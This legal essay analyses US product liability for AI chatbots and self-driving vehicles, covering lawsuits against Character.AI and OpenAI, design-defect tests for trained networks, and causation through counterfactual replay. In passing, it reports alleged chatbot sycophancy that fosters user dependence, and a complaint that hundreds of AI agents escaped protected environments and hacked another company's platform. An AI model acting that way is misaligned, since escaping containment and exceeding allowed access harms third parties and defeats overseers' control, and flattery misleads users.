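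Conway let the product liability claims proceed on 21 May 2025. Florida follows Section 402A, which does not define a product, so she looked at how other courts had handled apps. She adopted the distinction from the Lyft case between a defect in the software and the ideas it conveys. Garcia's objections to sexual conversations and to the characters' remarks about suicide concerned content. But she also alleged that the company failed to confirm users' ages, gave them no reporting mechanism, did not let them exclude indecent material and programmed its characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway treated these as design choices. She held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

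The conversations themselves had allegedly harmed Setzer, but Conway reasoned that only the alleged design defects had made them possible. Drawn this way, the distinction favors plaintiffs, because a lawyer can trace almost any harmful output to something the developer chose to do or leave out, such as a filter. The distinction is also harder to draw in a learned system than in Lyft's app. A chatbot's human mannerisms and its sentences both come largely from training, so the same weights produce the "design" and the "expression". A missing age check is easier to separate from expression, because programmers can write one as ordinary code.

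Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and provided computing services tailored to Character Technologies. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Conway found that Garcia's allegations met this test. A developer that trains a driving network for another company's van could face the same kind of claim.

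Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision does not bind other courts. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope, or that lawsuits might destroy the AI industry. The parties settled on confidential terms before a court could decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

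### A verdict without product liability

Kuhl had already reached the opposite conclusion about social media in October 2023, when she decided that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube were not products. The plaintiffs in her court said that these platforms had addicted them as children. Kuhl reasoned that the platforms were not tangible and that consumers did not all receive the same thing, because algorithms tailored the platforms to each user. She also thought it would be hard to weigh a platform's risks against its benefits, because nobody could easily define what functions it needed to have. In a passage that SCOCAblog quotes, she wrote that applying product liability would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She thought negligence was a better way to judge what she saw as a course of conduct towards users.

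The following month, a federal judge handling parallel cases took a middle course by assessing platforms' individual functions instead of classifying whole platforms. She found several functions similar enough to tangible goods to count as products. In *Neville v. Snap*, a case about minors who died after buying fentanyl through Snapchat, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue.

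The first verdict in Kuhl's court came on 25 March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known publicly as Kaley, said that using social media as a child had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Jurors found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms (Fortune, 2026). They awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Kuhl rejected challenges to the verdict in June.

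The case shows that a plaintiff can lose the argument about products and still win. Evidence that a company knew about a danger and did little about it helps prove negligence, and a jury may not care much about the legal category. But *K.G.M.* is a weaker guide to cases where an agent surprises its makers. Kuhl stressed in 2023 that the platforms' alleged effects on children were "features" and not "bugs", so the plaintiffs did not need a doctrine designed for unanticipated defects. A van that fails to brake for a woman pushing a bicycle has a bug, and its developer may have worked hard to prevent it. That is much closer to the problem strict liability was meant to solve, according to Kuhl's account of the doctrine's history.

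### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

California's courts face the same choice over ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve lawsuits against its maker, OpenAI, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431 (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move, but the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, opposed it.

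The original petition covered eight cases about GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT. Five concerned deaths, and in the other three the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had caused them to develop delusional disorders. All eight included claims for design defect and failure to warn, in both strict liability and negligence, and for unfair business practices. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. They pointed to its memory of intimate details, imitation of human empathy, constant availability and persistence in continuing conversations. They also complained of its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users. The Raines also invoke the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

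These theories fit Conway's distinction well because they mostly concern features rather than particular statements. The plaintiffs also emphasised that everyone had used the same version of ChatGPT. This partly answers Kuhl's point about tailoring, though the memory feature makes the system behave differently for each user. Sycophancy is the hardest feature to classify because it is a general tendency that a developer can measure and reduce, but users encounter it only through what the chatbot tells them.

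Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI has blamed Raine's death on misuse of ChatGPT and argued that its liability is limited. If the argument for limited liability rests on terms that users accepted, whether ChatGPT is a product becomes especially important, because under the Third Restatement the seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer or waiver to defeat an otherwise valid claim for personal injury. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a separate federal case, about a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Suicide and crime also raise the question of whether a person's own act breaks the chain of causation, which is an issue of proximate cause.

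Murphy's order paused all challenges to the plaintiffs' pleadings until the cases had a permanent judge. It did not address whether ChatGPT is a product, and no judge in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled on that question by December 2026. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related lawsuit about a man who killed his mother and himself, reasoning that the state proceedings would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Plaintiffs filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October, and one of the groups representing them expects these to join the coordinated state cases, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

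### Speech and platform immunity

A company can also argue that the First Amendment's protection of speech bars liability for what its chatbot produces. This argument has succeeded for older media. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a claim that song lyrics had incited a listener to kill himself, because the plaintiffs could not show that the music was intended and likely to cause imminent suicides.

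Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not yet prepared to hold that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots with video game characters and social media without explaining why the similarities mattered. Conway also relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether a platform that leaves decisions to an AI model is still making an expressive choice. Even if chatbot output is speech, *McCollum* may be a poor comparison, because the singer addressed the general public, whereas a chatbot responds to one person and may have been told that this person is suicidal.

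The other main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects a website from many claims about its users' posts, but not from liability for its own speech. A chatbot company will struggle to show that someone else provided text its own model generated. Social media companies have a better argument, but Kuhl rejected it when Meta and Google asked for a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 does not address design choices and noted that the jury had repeatedly been told to ignore content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

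Neither defence should matter much when an agent acts physically, for example by driving a van into a pedestrian, because that doesn't involve expressing an idea or publishing someone's post.

### Purely financial harm

Under the economic loss rule, someone who suffers only a financial loss generally cannot recover it in tort. Traynor, the judge who had championed strict liability, applied this limit in *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), a case about a truck that bounced violently. He thought strict liability should cover physical injuries, while recovery of a buyer's lost profits should depend on what the seller had promised. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), after faulty ship turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court did not want tort law to override the bargains buyers make when they negotiate a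 warranty or accept a lower price without one. The details and exceptions vary by state.

Suppose an accounting firm pays $12,000 a year for an AI agent that organises its files. The agent deletes the firm's client records, and the firm loses $400,000 in repair costs and business. Nobody is hurt, so the economic loss rule will probably limit the firm to claims under its contract with the supplier. If the contract caps damages at one year's fees, the firm can recover at most $12,000. The rule does not cover damage to property other than the product itself, so the firm might argue that the agent damaged its property. That argument would depend on whether the court regarded electronic records as property, and courts have not treated data consistently.

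If a similar agent at a hospital deletes a patient's allergy record and a doctor then prescribes a drug that injures her, she can seek compensation for her medical bills, lost wages, and pain. The bills and wages are financial losses, but the rule does not exclude them because they result from a bodily injury. If the hospital loses income because of the same error, it will usually be in the accounting firm's position. Cases like the patient's have begun to appear. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that allegedly led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

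Courts' treatment of psychological harm is less predictable. Such harm is not an economic loss, and the *K.G.M.* jury awarded damages for depression and anxiety. But courts have traditionally restricted claims for emotional harm without physical injury, and the restrictions differ between states. The ChatGPT plaintiffs who survived may therefore face an obstacle that the families of those who died do not.

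The economic loss rule can be harshest on strangers, who had no chance to negotiate a contract. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover lost income in negligence. A company disrupted by somebody else's AI agent could face the same limit, although other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, might help.

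In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges an incident of this kind, in which hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked into another company's online platform. It also alleges that OpenAI did not discover this for days. The groups are asking only for an injunction, a court order to change the companies' conduct. This approach avoids both the product question and the economic loss rule, but it would not compensate anyone whose systems the agents had entered.

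### Proposals to classify AI as a product

Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product, largely because its developers are usually in the best position to discover and reduce its risks. Traynor had used the same reasoning about manufacturers. SCOCAblog's article applies it to social media and answers Kuhl's objection about tailoring by arguing that the company distributes the same algorithm to everyone, even if the algorithm shows different things to different people. The article also argues that a company is selling a product when it replaces human judgement with an automated system, such as an AI medical app or an autonomous vehicle.

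The argument for treating an AI agent as a product is convincing when a developer releases the agent with one fixed set of weights. It is less convincing when a deployer retrains the agent or connects it to new tools, because the system that causes the harm may then differ from the one the developer released. A court that treated the agent as a product would still have to decide whether it was the developer's product or the deployer's.

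Legislators could settle by statute whether an AI agent is a product, as the European Union did by classifying software as one. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system harms them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that can make predictions or decisions or take actions towards a set of objectives, so it would probably cover both a chatbot and the van's driving network.

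The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists no action on the bill since it was introduced and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the same day. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

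## Defective design when behaviour was trained, not written

If a court treats an AI agent as a product, the plaintiff must show what was wrong with it. With a learned policy, the plaintiff will nearly always allege a design defect, because every copy runs the same weights. The delivery van's developer never wrote a rule about pedestrians pushing bicycles at dusk, so the injured woman's lawyers have no rule to criticise. They can argue that the van was less safe than people expect a vehicle to be, or they can propose a safer design. Some states require the plaintiff to propose a safer design. Sharkey counts few such states, but the two law professors who drafted the Third Restatement have called this requirement the strong majority rule.

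### What an ordinary consumer expects

Under the consumer expectations test, jurors can judge the van by what it did, as they could judge the car in *Benavides*, so nobody has to discuss the network.

It is hard to decide what people expect of a system that everyone knows to be imperfect. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that the expectations must be reasonable and that a developer can shape them with information and warnings. The van's developer might warn buyers that the vehicle detects objects poorly at dusk. But the buyer is a delivery company, and the woman in the road has not seen the warning. It would be odd if a warning to the company lowered the standard of safety owed to her.

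Trained systems also make mistakes that people rarely make. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. A system can make such mistakes even if it crashes less often than human drivers. Jurors are well able to judge these mistakes, but less able to judge whether a van should have braked half a second earlier in poor light. The California Supreme Court made roughly this distinction in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). It reserved the consumer-expectations test for failures that jurors can assess from everyday experience, such as a car that explodes while idling at a traffic light, and left technical trade-offs to the risk-utility test.

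Critics think that the consumer-expectations test has no independent content. *Restatement Third, Torts*, an article defending the 1998 rules, argues that reasonable consumers can expect only a reasonable design, not one that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury while exposing other users to equal or greater dangers. Clune (2024) replies that the usual criticisms caricature the test, which courts have refined since 1965, and that it meets a need the risk-utility test cannot meet alone. That need is clear with a learned policy, because a plaintiff may have compelling evidence that a self-driving van drove badly but no means of building a better network.

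### Where the design is

A plaintiff proposing an alternative design must first decide what the existing design includes. Herbosch describes a narrow view, in which the product is only the weights and the operations that turn inputs into outputs, and a broad view that adds the underlying model and the training process. There is also ordinary code around the network that limits what the vehicle may do.

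The weights are the nearest thing to a blueprint of the van's behaviour, but no expert can say what the value of any single weight should have been. The effect of changing one weight depends on the others, and engineers have to run the network to discover it. A realistic alternative design is another complete set of weights, such as an earlier release or a candidate that the developer trained and rejected. The plaintiff can prove that such a set was feasible by showing that it existed, and her expert can run it on the sensor recordings from the crash to see whether the van would have braked. If so, she still has to show that the alternative was no more dangerous in other situations.

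Changes to the training data or the objective are easier to describe. The developer could have collected more recordings of pedestrians at dusk, or it could have made errors in those scenes count for more. In the behaviour-cloning sum, this means multiplying each penalty by an importance factor, w:

Σ w · ℓ( π(s; θ), a )

If w is 10 for moments with a pedestrian at dusk and 1 for everything else, training will adjust the weights more strongly to avoid errors at dusk. Proving that this would have helped is expensive, because someone has to retrain the network with the developer's code and data and a great deal of computing power, then test the result. Two training runs on the same data can also produce networks that behave differently, so one success may be luck. The developer's own experiments are cheaper proof. If its engineers once added dusk scenes and found that the network missed half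 as many pedestrians, the plaintiff can use their result. She cannot demand unlimited training, though, because, as Herbosch points out, the gains eventually become so small that it is unreasonable to require more.

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its parts, and it determines which sensors the network can use. The plaintiff might argue that the van needed lidar, which measures distance with laser light and works in the dark, or a separate pedestrian detector that could trigger the brakes by itself. A rival vehicle with that equipment is good evidence that the change was feasible. The developer will probably answer that the plaintiff is describing a different vehicle at a different price, so she will need figures for the cost of the hardware, retraining and testing.

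The code around the network is usually the best target. It might cap the van's speed at dusk, keep the van off unlit roads or call a remote operator when the network is uncertain. An engineer can specify such a limit in a sentence and estimate its cost from delivery schedules. Its benefit may be provable without explaining how the network works. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a van travelling at 25 mph instead of 40 needs about 61 per cent less road to stop once the brakes are on. The complaints in *Benavides* that were easiest to understand, about geographic limits and driver monitoring, also concerned this surrounding code.

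Some groups object to liability for leaving out a safety layer. The International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research group, wrote a letter opposing a California appeals court ruling that recognised a duty to equip commercial trucks with technologies such as automatic emergency braking, arguing that plaintiffs had always needed to show a defect in the product that actually injured them. This argument is fair for an optional extra on a truck with a competent driver, but a driverless van depends on its limits and monitors whenever the network fails, so they are hard to treat as extras.

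The alternative could even be a van with a human driver. Herbosch thinks courts should consider such an alternative when people already do the same job without AI, but a product that lacks the AI's particular advantages may not be a reasonable substitute.

### The cost of a dusk speed limit

Suppose the van fleet injures eight pedestrians a year at dusk, and the average injury costs $3 million. A dusk speed limit would reduce the number to three, but slower deliveries would cost the fleet $7 million a year. The saving is:

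(8 − 3) × $3 million = $15 million

This is more than $7 million, so a van without the limit fails the risk-utility test. A van with the limit would still injure three people a year, but it would pass unless somebody found another precaution worth its cost.

Juries seldom do this calculation explicitly, but each side's experts will dispute its numbers. If the limit prevented two injuries instead of five, it would save $6 million and the developer would win. The counts are also small, so if eight and three simply came from two similar years, one without the limit and one with it, chance could explain much of the gap. Even if the limit had no effect, 11 injuries would split at least this unevenly in its favour about 11 per cent of the time. The experts would therefore want simulations or several years of data, although a civil plaintiff does not need scientific certainty.

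Now suppose that the plaintiff proposes a retrained network instead. It prevents six of the injuries at dusk but causes seven more in rain:

(6 − 7) × $3 million = −$3 million

The retrained network is worse even if retraining is free. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the plaintiff's alternative must be "practical, feasible, and safer overall". The instructions also quote the Third Restatement's notes, which call the need for greater overall safety "axiomatic". The woman's proposal therefore fails even if her own injury is among the six.

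Side effects like this are common because the same weights produce the van's behaviour in every scene. Retraining might make the network brake more readily for dim, indistinct shapes, which at dusk are sometimes people. In rain, the van might then brake for spray and reflections that look similar, and the cars behind could run into it. This fault is known as phantom braking. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) discusses it as a common explanation for rear-end collisions with automated vehicles. Tesla argued in *Benavides* that the plaintiffs' preferred design would have caused phantom braking.

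A good lawyer would then revise the proposal so that the van used the retrained network on dry evenings and the original one at all other times. If this prevented all six dusk injuries and added none in rain, it would save $18 million a year, less the cost of testing and maintaining two networks. The developer might reply that some evenings are wet, and that the van could behave erratically when it switched networks. Each side would need test results for a design that nobody had built before the lawsuit.

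Under the jury instructions from New Jersey Courts, a design is not automatically defective because another would have been better on balance. The risk must also have been foreseeable when the developer chose the design. Herbosch notes that the victim of an autonomous vehicle may have to show that it was reasonable to anticipate and test for her kind of crash. Adding one scene to a test programme might cost $2,000, but if the developer had no reason to pick that scene from 50,000 others, it would have had to test them all, for $100 million. The defence that a crash was unforeseeable is much stronger for bizarre accidents than for the van's. Koopman and Widen list pedestrians who cross away from official crossings among the behaviours a vehicle should be ready for, and they link the failure to plan for them to a death caused by an Uber test vehicle in 2018.

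### Human drivers, fleets and rivals as benchmarks

In these calculations, the van competes with a modified version of itself. Several scholars would prefer to compare it with something that already exists.

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, would compare the automated vehicle with a careful human driver. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman 2023) proposes a legal fiction, the "computer driver", which would let the law apply rules about drivers to a piece of equipment. Under the scheme in Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a jury could find the computer driver negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would have taken in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would be responsible. The woman would not need to propose another network, only to persuade jurors that a careful driver would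 have avoided hitting her. This would make trials over ordinary collisions much cheaper.

Judging a self-driving van against a careful human driver can be too generous to the manufacturer. If the van hit a pedestrian on a road so dark that nobody could have seen her, a careful driver would have hit her too. But the van might have had a sensor that detected her, and a cheap change might have connected it to the brakes. The risk-utility test would cover that failure, but the human comparison might not, unless jurors imagined a careful driver with the van's sensors.

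According to the notes to an interview in Tucker Ellis' *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Geistfeld argued in 2017 that one operating system in effect drives an entire fleet. He concluded that courts should judge its driving by the fleet's performance, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash, rather than compare it with an individual driver. A manufacturer would meet its duty of reasonable design if testing before launch showed that the fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would also have to tell buyers about the remaining risk, which it could do by disclosing the cost of insuring the vehicle. Geistfeld would keep strict liability for broken hardware and programming errors, and would hold manufacturers liable for protecting their customers at the expense of bystanders.

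The proposal's great attraction is that manufacturers would know roughly what liability they faced before launch. However, it is harder to apply to a learned policy than it first appears. If the van fails to detect the woman because its training data contained few people at dusk, one could call this a programming error, for which the developer is strictly liable, or the normal imperfection of a functioning system, for which the fleet's record excuses the developer. Geistfeld's views carry some weight because he and Ramakrishnan are now reporters for the American Law Institute's AI liability project, which was still at the drafting stage in May 2026. In Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), he stressed that AI systems evolve and behave probabilistically.

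Ryan Abbott, another law professor, also relies on average safety but would use it to change the liability rule. Abbott imagines a human driver who causes one death per 100 million miles and a computer driver that causes one per billion miles. If each drives ten billion miles, 110 people die. Making the computer ten times safer reduces the total to 101, whereas replacing the person with a second, unimproved computer reduces it to 20. Abbott concludes that the law should encourage automation even if that weakens the incentive to perfect it. A manufacturer that proved its computer was safer than a person on average would be liable only in negligence. The jury would judge what the computer did, not how engineers had designed it. If later crash data contradicted the manufacturer's figures, strict liability would apply again.

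The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how much liability costs keep people driving themselves. Abbott's proposal may also help manufacturers less than it seems to, because the risk-utility test for design defects is already close to negligence. The change would matter most in states that use the consumer expectations test.

Benchmarks based on averages can also be misleading. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A fleet that drives on easy roads in good weather will therefore look safer than it is. The average human driver also has an older car with fewer safety features, and the figures for human drivers include drunk drivers. In one analysis they cite, cars with a driving automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with the feature on than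 with it off. Those cars still did better than the national fleet because they had other safety equipment.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen give the American rate as about one death per 74 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show from its record alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. To show that it was twice as safe, it would need 444 million miles without a death. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, but on many versions of its software. Injuries are far more common, so they will provide useful evidence sooner.

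Even a perfectly measured average would not show whether the vans should have had the speed limit, which matters most to the injured woman. Suppose the van fleet injures eight pedestrians a year on its routes at dusk, where human drivers would have injured 20. The fleet is two and a half times as safe, but the speed limit would still prevent five more injuries for $7 million. The limit's cost and benefit do not depend on how many pedestrians human drivers would have injured. The law professor David Owen, whom New Jersey Courts quote, describes the issue in a design case as whether the manufacturer was right to leave out the particular feature that the plaintiff proposes.

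Average harm can also fall while danger shifts from one group to another. Koopman and Widen quote a researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They add that a perfect record over the previous 40 years does not excuse a driver in court for running a red light. The design test examines the company's decision to put the fleet on the road without the limit. The company made that choice even if, as it might object, a fleet's errors are a single statistical phenomenon, whereas a driver chooses each time.

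The fleet's record is still relevant. A manufacturer would naturally cite it against a claim that the van should have had a human driver, and it may be the best available evidence when nobody can identify a safer design. Marchant (2012) listed three main uncertainties about manufacturers' liability, one of which was how much weight juries and judges would give to overall safety. *Benavides* did little to resolve that uncertainty, because the case centred on a system that needed a human supervisor.

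A rival system is a more useful benchmark than a human or an average when the dispute is about feasibility. If a competitor's van, on sale at the same time, stops for a pedestrian in a reconstruction of the crash, the developer will struggle to argue that stopping was impossible. The developer's experts will look for differences in sensors, price and operating conditions, and for situations in which the rival does worse. The comparison helps show what a particular precaution achieves and what it costs, but it should not become a rule that every system except the best is defective.

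### Inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect

In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) suggests a way to lighten the plaintiff's heavy burden. If the product is only the finished weights, training data resembles a material used to make them, and poor data resembles bad steel. Herbosch calls the two kinds of flaw "functionally equivalent". Courts could then classify inadequate data, or inadequate training more broadly, as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable.

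Herbosch's reasons are mainly economic. Like Sharkey, he thinks developers are best placed to reduce the risks, and he adds that they can spread the cost of safety measures through their prices. If a developer escapes liability because it acted reasonably, the victim bears the whole loss, and the developer has less reason to invest in safety or in systems that people can understand. Herbosch would make exceptions where a well-informed deployer chose to take the risk, or where the technology benefits society so widely that the public should share the cost, for example through compulsory insurance.

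One objection is that the van matches its intended design exactly, since its weights are an accurate copy of the ones the developer tested and approved. This objection defeated a similar argument in *Benavides*. Herbosch concedes that no established case law treats training data this way, and that data is only one source of bad outputs.

The proposal works best when the data departs from the developer's own specification. If the developer told its contractors to label anyone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, and they labelled 4,000 of these people as parked bicycles, the training set would not be the one the developer intended. A court could call this a manufacturing defect without changing the definition. It should not matter that the error reached every van, because using the wrong steel in every car would still be a manufacturing defect.

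Missing data is different because a developer can collect few dusk recordings and still follow its plan. The complaint is then that the plan was poor. To decide whether the data was "inadequate", a court would have to ask how many dusk scenes the developer should have collected and at what cost, which is the risk-utility test again. The alternative, treating any harmful error as proof of bad training, would make developers insurers of their systems. Some people would welcome this, but it is a much bigger change than reclassifying a component.

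Herbosch argues more broadly that tort law needs refinement, not replacement. He blames calls for new regimes on "technological exceptionalism", the belief that new technology requires new law, and notes that courts have handled opaque causes before, especially in medicine. The van example mostly supports him, because courts can apply the existing tests to a learned policy whenever the plaintiff can identify a limit, a monitor or a rival system that would have helped. The cases are harder when the only possible improvement is to the training. There, his proposed refinement would replace a standard close to negligence with strict liability for a large share of AI failures. He also accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary if AI keeps advancing rapidly.

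### Updates after sale

Product liability law traditionally judges a product as it was when it left the seller. This is simple to apply to a ladder, but a self-driving van may run a dozen versions of its software over its life, and each new set of weights can change its behaviour in every situation. The sensible approach is to treat each release as a new design and to judge the version running at the time of the crash by the knowledge and technology available when the developer released it. If the deployer trains the system further, the plaintiff may be unable to show that the defect was present when the developer supplied it.

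After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, Musk said that a forthcoming update would probably have prevented it. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. A judge may admit the fix for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The rule also does not cover a fix made before the injury, so if the developer finished a better network in March and the crash happened in April, the jury can hear about it. California's courts do not apply the state's equivalent rule to strict product liability claims, so a later update can help prove the defect there.

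American law imposes no general duty to improve a product after selling it. Under the Third Restatement, a seller may have to warn about dangers it discovers later, but it is normally liable for failing to recall a product only if a regulator ordered the recall or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Judges developed these rules for products that had left the maker's control. A software developer, however, can update every van overnight, and copying the new weights costs almost nothing, although testing them still costs money. Burke Robertson (2024) argues that the legal system should recognise and encourage regular vehicle updates. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, goes further than American law: a manufacturer that still controls a product can be liable if it fails to supply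 an update needed to keep the product safe.

A duty to update would have to allow time for testing. Koopman and Widen warn that a faulty release could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the company withdrew it, because the same error would reach every vehicle at once. The retrained network in the van example would cause such a cluster on the first wet day. Updates also make a fleet's safety record harder to use, since software no longer in use may have driven most of its miles. A developer that cites those miles in its defence should have to show that the new version drives at least as well as the old one in the conditions of the crash.

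## But-for causation when a network made the decision

A plaintiff who has proved that the van's design was defective must still prove that the defect caused her injury. Under the but-for test, she must identify the defect and show that the van would not have hit her that evening without it. In *Benavides*, applying this test mostly meant judging how George McGee would have driven without the defect. Jurors have some experience of how people behave, but none of how a different neural network would have driven the same road.

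### The world without the defect

Suppose the van was travelling at 40 mph and began to brake hard when it was 15 metres from the woman. Her lawyers say it should have had a dusk speed limit of 25 mph. An engineer can test this with the formula for stopping distance, v² / 2a, where v is the speed and a is the deceleration, here 7 metres per second squared:

At 40 mph (17.9 m/s): 17.9² / (2 × 7) = 22.9 metres

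At 25 mph (11.2 m/s): 11.2² / (2 × 7) = 9.0 metres

The real van could not stop in 15 metres and hit her at about 23 mph. The slower van would have stopped with six metres to spare. For this comparison, the engineer changed one number and did not alter the network.

Even this calculation assumes that the network would have started braking at the same distance. If it never braked, the slower van would have hit her too, and the missing limit would account only for the difference in her injuries. A slower van would also have arrived later, perhaps after she had crossed, but courts usually treat such luck as a question of proximate cause.

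If her lawyers instead argue that the developer trained the network badly, they have no formula and must imagine one of many possible alternative networks. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained one driving policy further on three different mixtures of traffic scenarios and tested the resulting policies in the same scene. One accepted a narrow gap and collided with another vehicle. Another avoided that conflict but then swerved off the road. The third slowed down early and finished safely. The researchers caution that these cases do not show which feature of the training scenarios made the difference. Similarly, the injured woman might be able to prove that some other training would have prevented her injury, but not that the training she calls reasonable would have.

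The plaintiff must use the same alternative design to prove both the defect and causation. She can't show that a speed limit's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and then rely on a retrained network to show that she would have escaped harm. A sensible lawyer will therefore look for a defect where it is easy to work out what would have happened without it, even if the network's failure to recognise her explains the crash more naturally.

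### Counterfactual replay

When arithmetic is not enough, an expert can use counterfactual replay, which means running the recorded situation again with one thing changed to see whether the harm still occurs. The expert rebuilds the road in a simulator from the van's logs, installs the version of the network that was running at the time, and checks that the simulated van hits the woman. The expert then adds the speed limit or installs the alternative network and runs the scene again. The expert does not need to explain what happened inside the network.

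The simulator is unavoidable because, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out, real driving produces only one outcome for each episode. The researchers ran each simulated scene three times: as it had happened, with the car moving differently while everything else stayed the same, and with the car moving differently and the dangerous event removed. A version of the last run would be useful in court because it would show whether the alternative van is prone to phantom braking.

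Waymo has already used this technique to simulate what its cars would have done if their test drivers had not taken over (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). The simulations covered only a few seconds, which would be enough for most collisions with pedestrians. Waymo warned that its later models might give different outcomes for the same event, so two honest experts using different versions of a simulator could disagree about whether the van would have stopped.

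Part of the error comes from the images. Once the simulated van brakes, its cameras need views that the real cameras never recorded, so the simulator has to generate them. *CausalDrive* (2026) describes a severe visual gap between traditional graphics-based simulators and the real world. A network may react to a flaw in a shadow that no human would notice.

The simulator must also account for other road users. If it repeats their recorded movements exactly, they cannot respond to anything the van does differently. A car that was following the van will drive into it when the van brakes, a false collision that *CausalDrive* calls the "ghost effect". In the *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests, replayed traffic produced many such collisions. Simulated road users that had learned from recordings produced far fewer, but they also performed poorly when the vehicle's behaviour departed from the record.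 False collisions from behind will tend to favour the developer, because they make a safer design look dangerous. Replaying the woman's movements could favour either side, since she might have stepped back from a slowing van or hurried across in front of it.

Language-model agents are harder to replay, even though their surroundings are mostly text. A language model normally picks each word at random from weighted possibilities, so it can act differently on the same input. Engineers can reduce this randomness by setting a value called the temperature to zero. But Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that models running on a provider's shared computers still vary, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups its customers' requests. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replay repeats the recorded action. A model running alone on a local machine, with a fixed seed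 for its random numbers, replayed exactly.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of AI agents, sets similar conditions for an exact replay. The model's weights must be the same as on the day of the harm, the environment must use fixed seeds, and the server must run one replay at a time with no other work. A business that rents its model over the internet cannot arrange this alone. If the provider has retired the version that caused the harm, nobody outside the provider can replay it. The van's log records which version was running, but that is useful only if the developer kept the weights, so the woman's lawyers should ask for them early.

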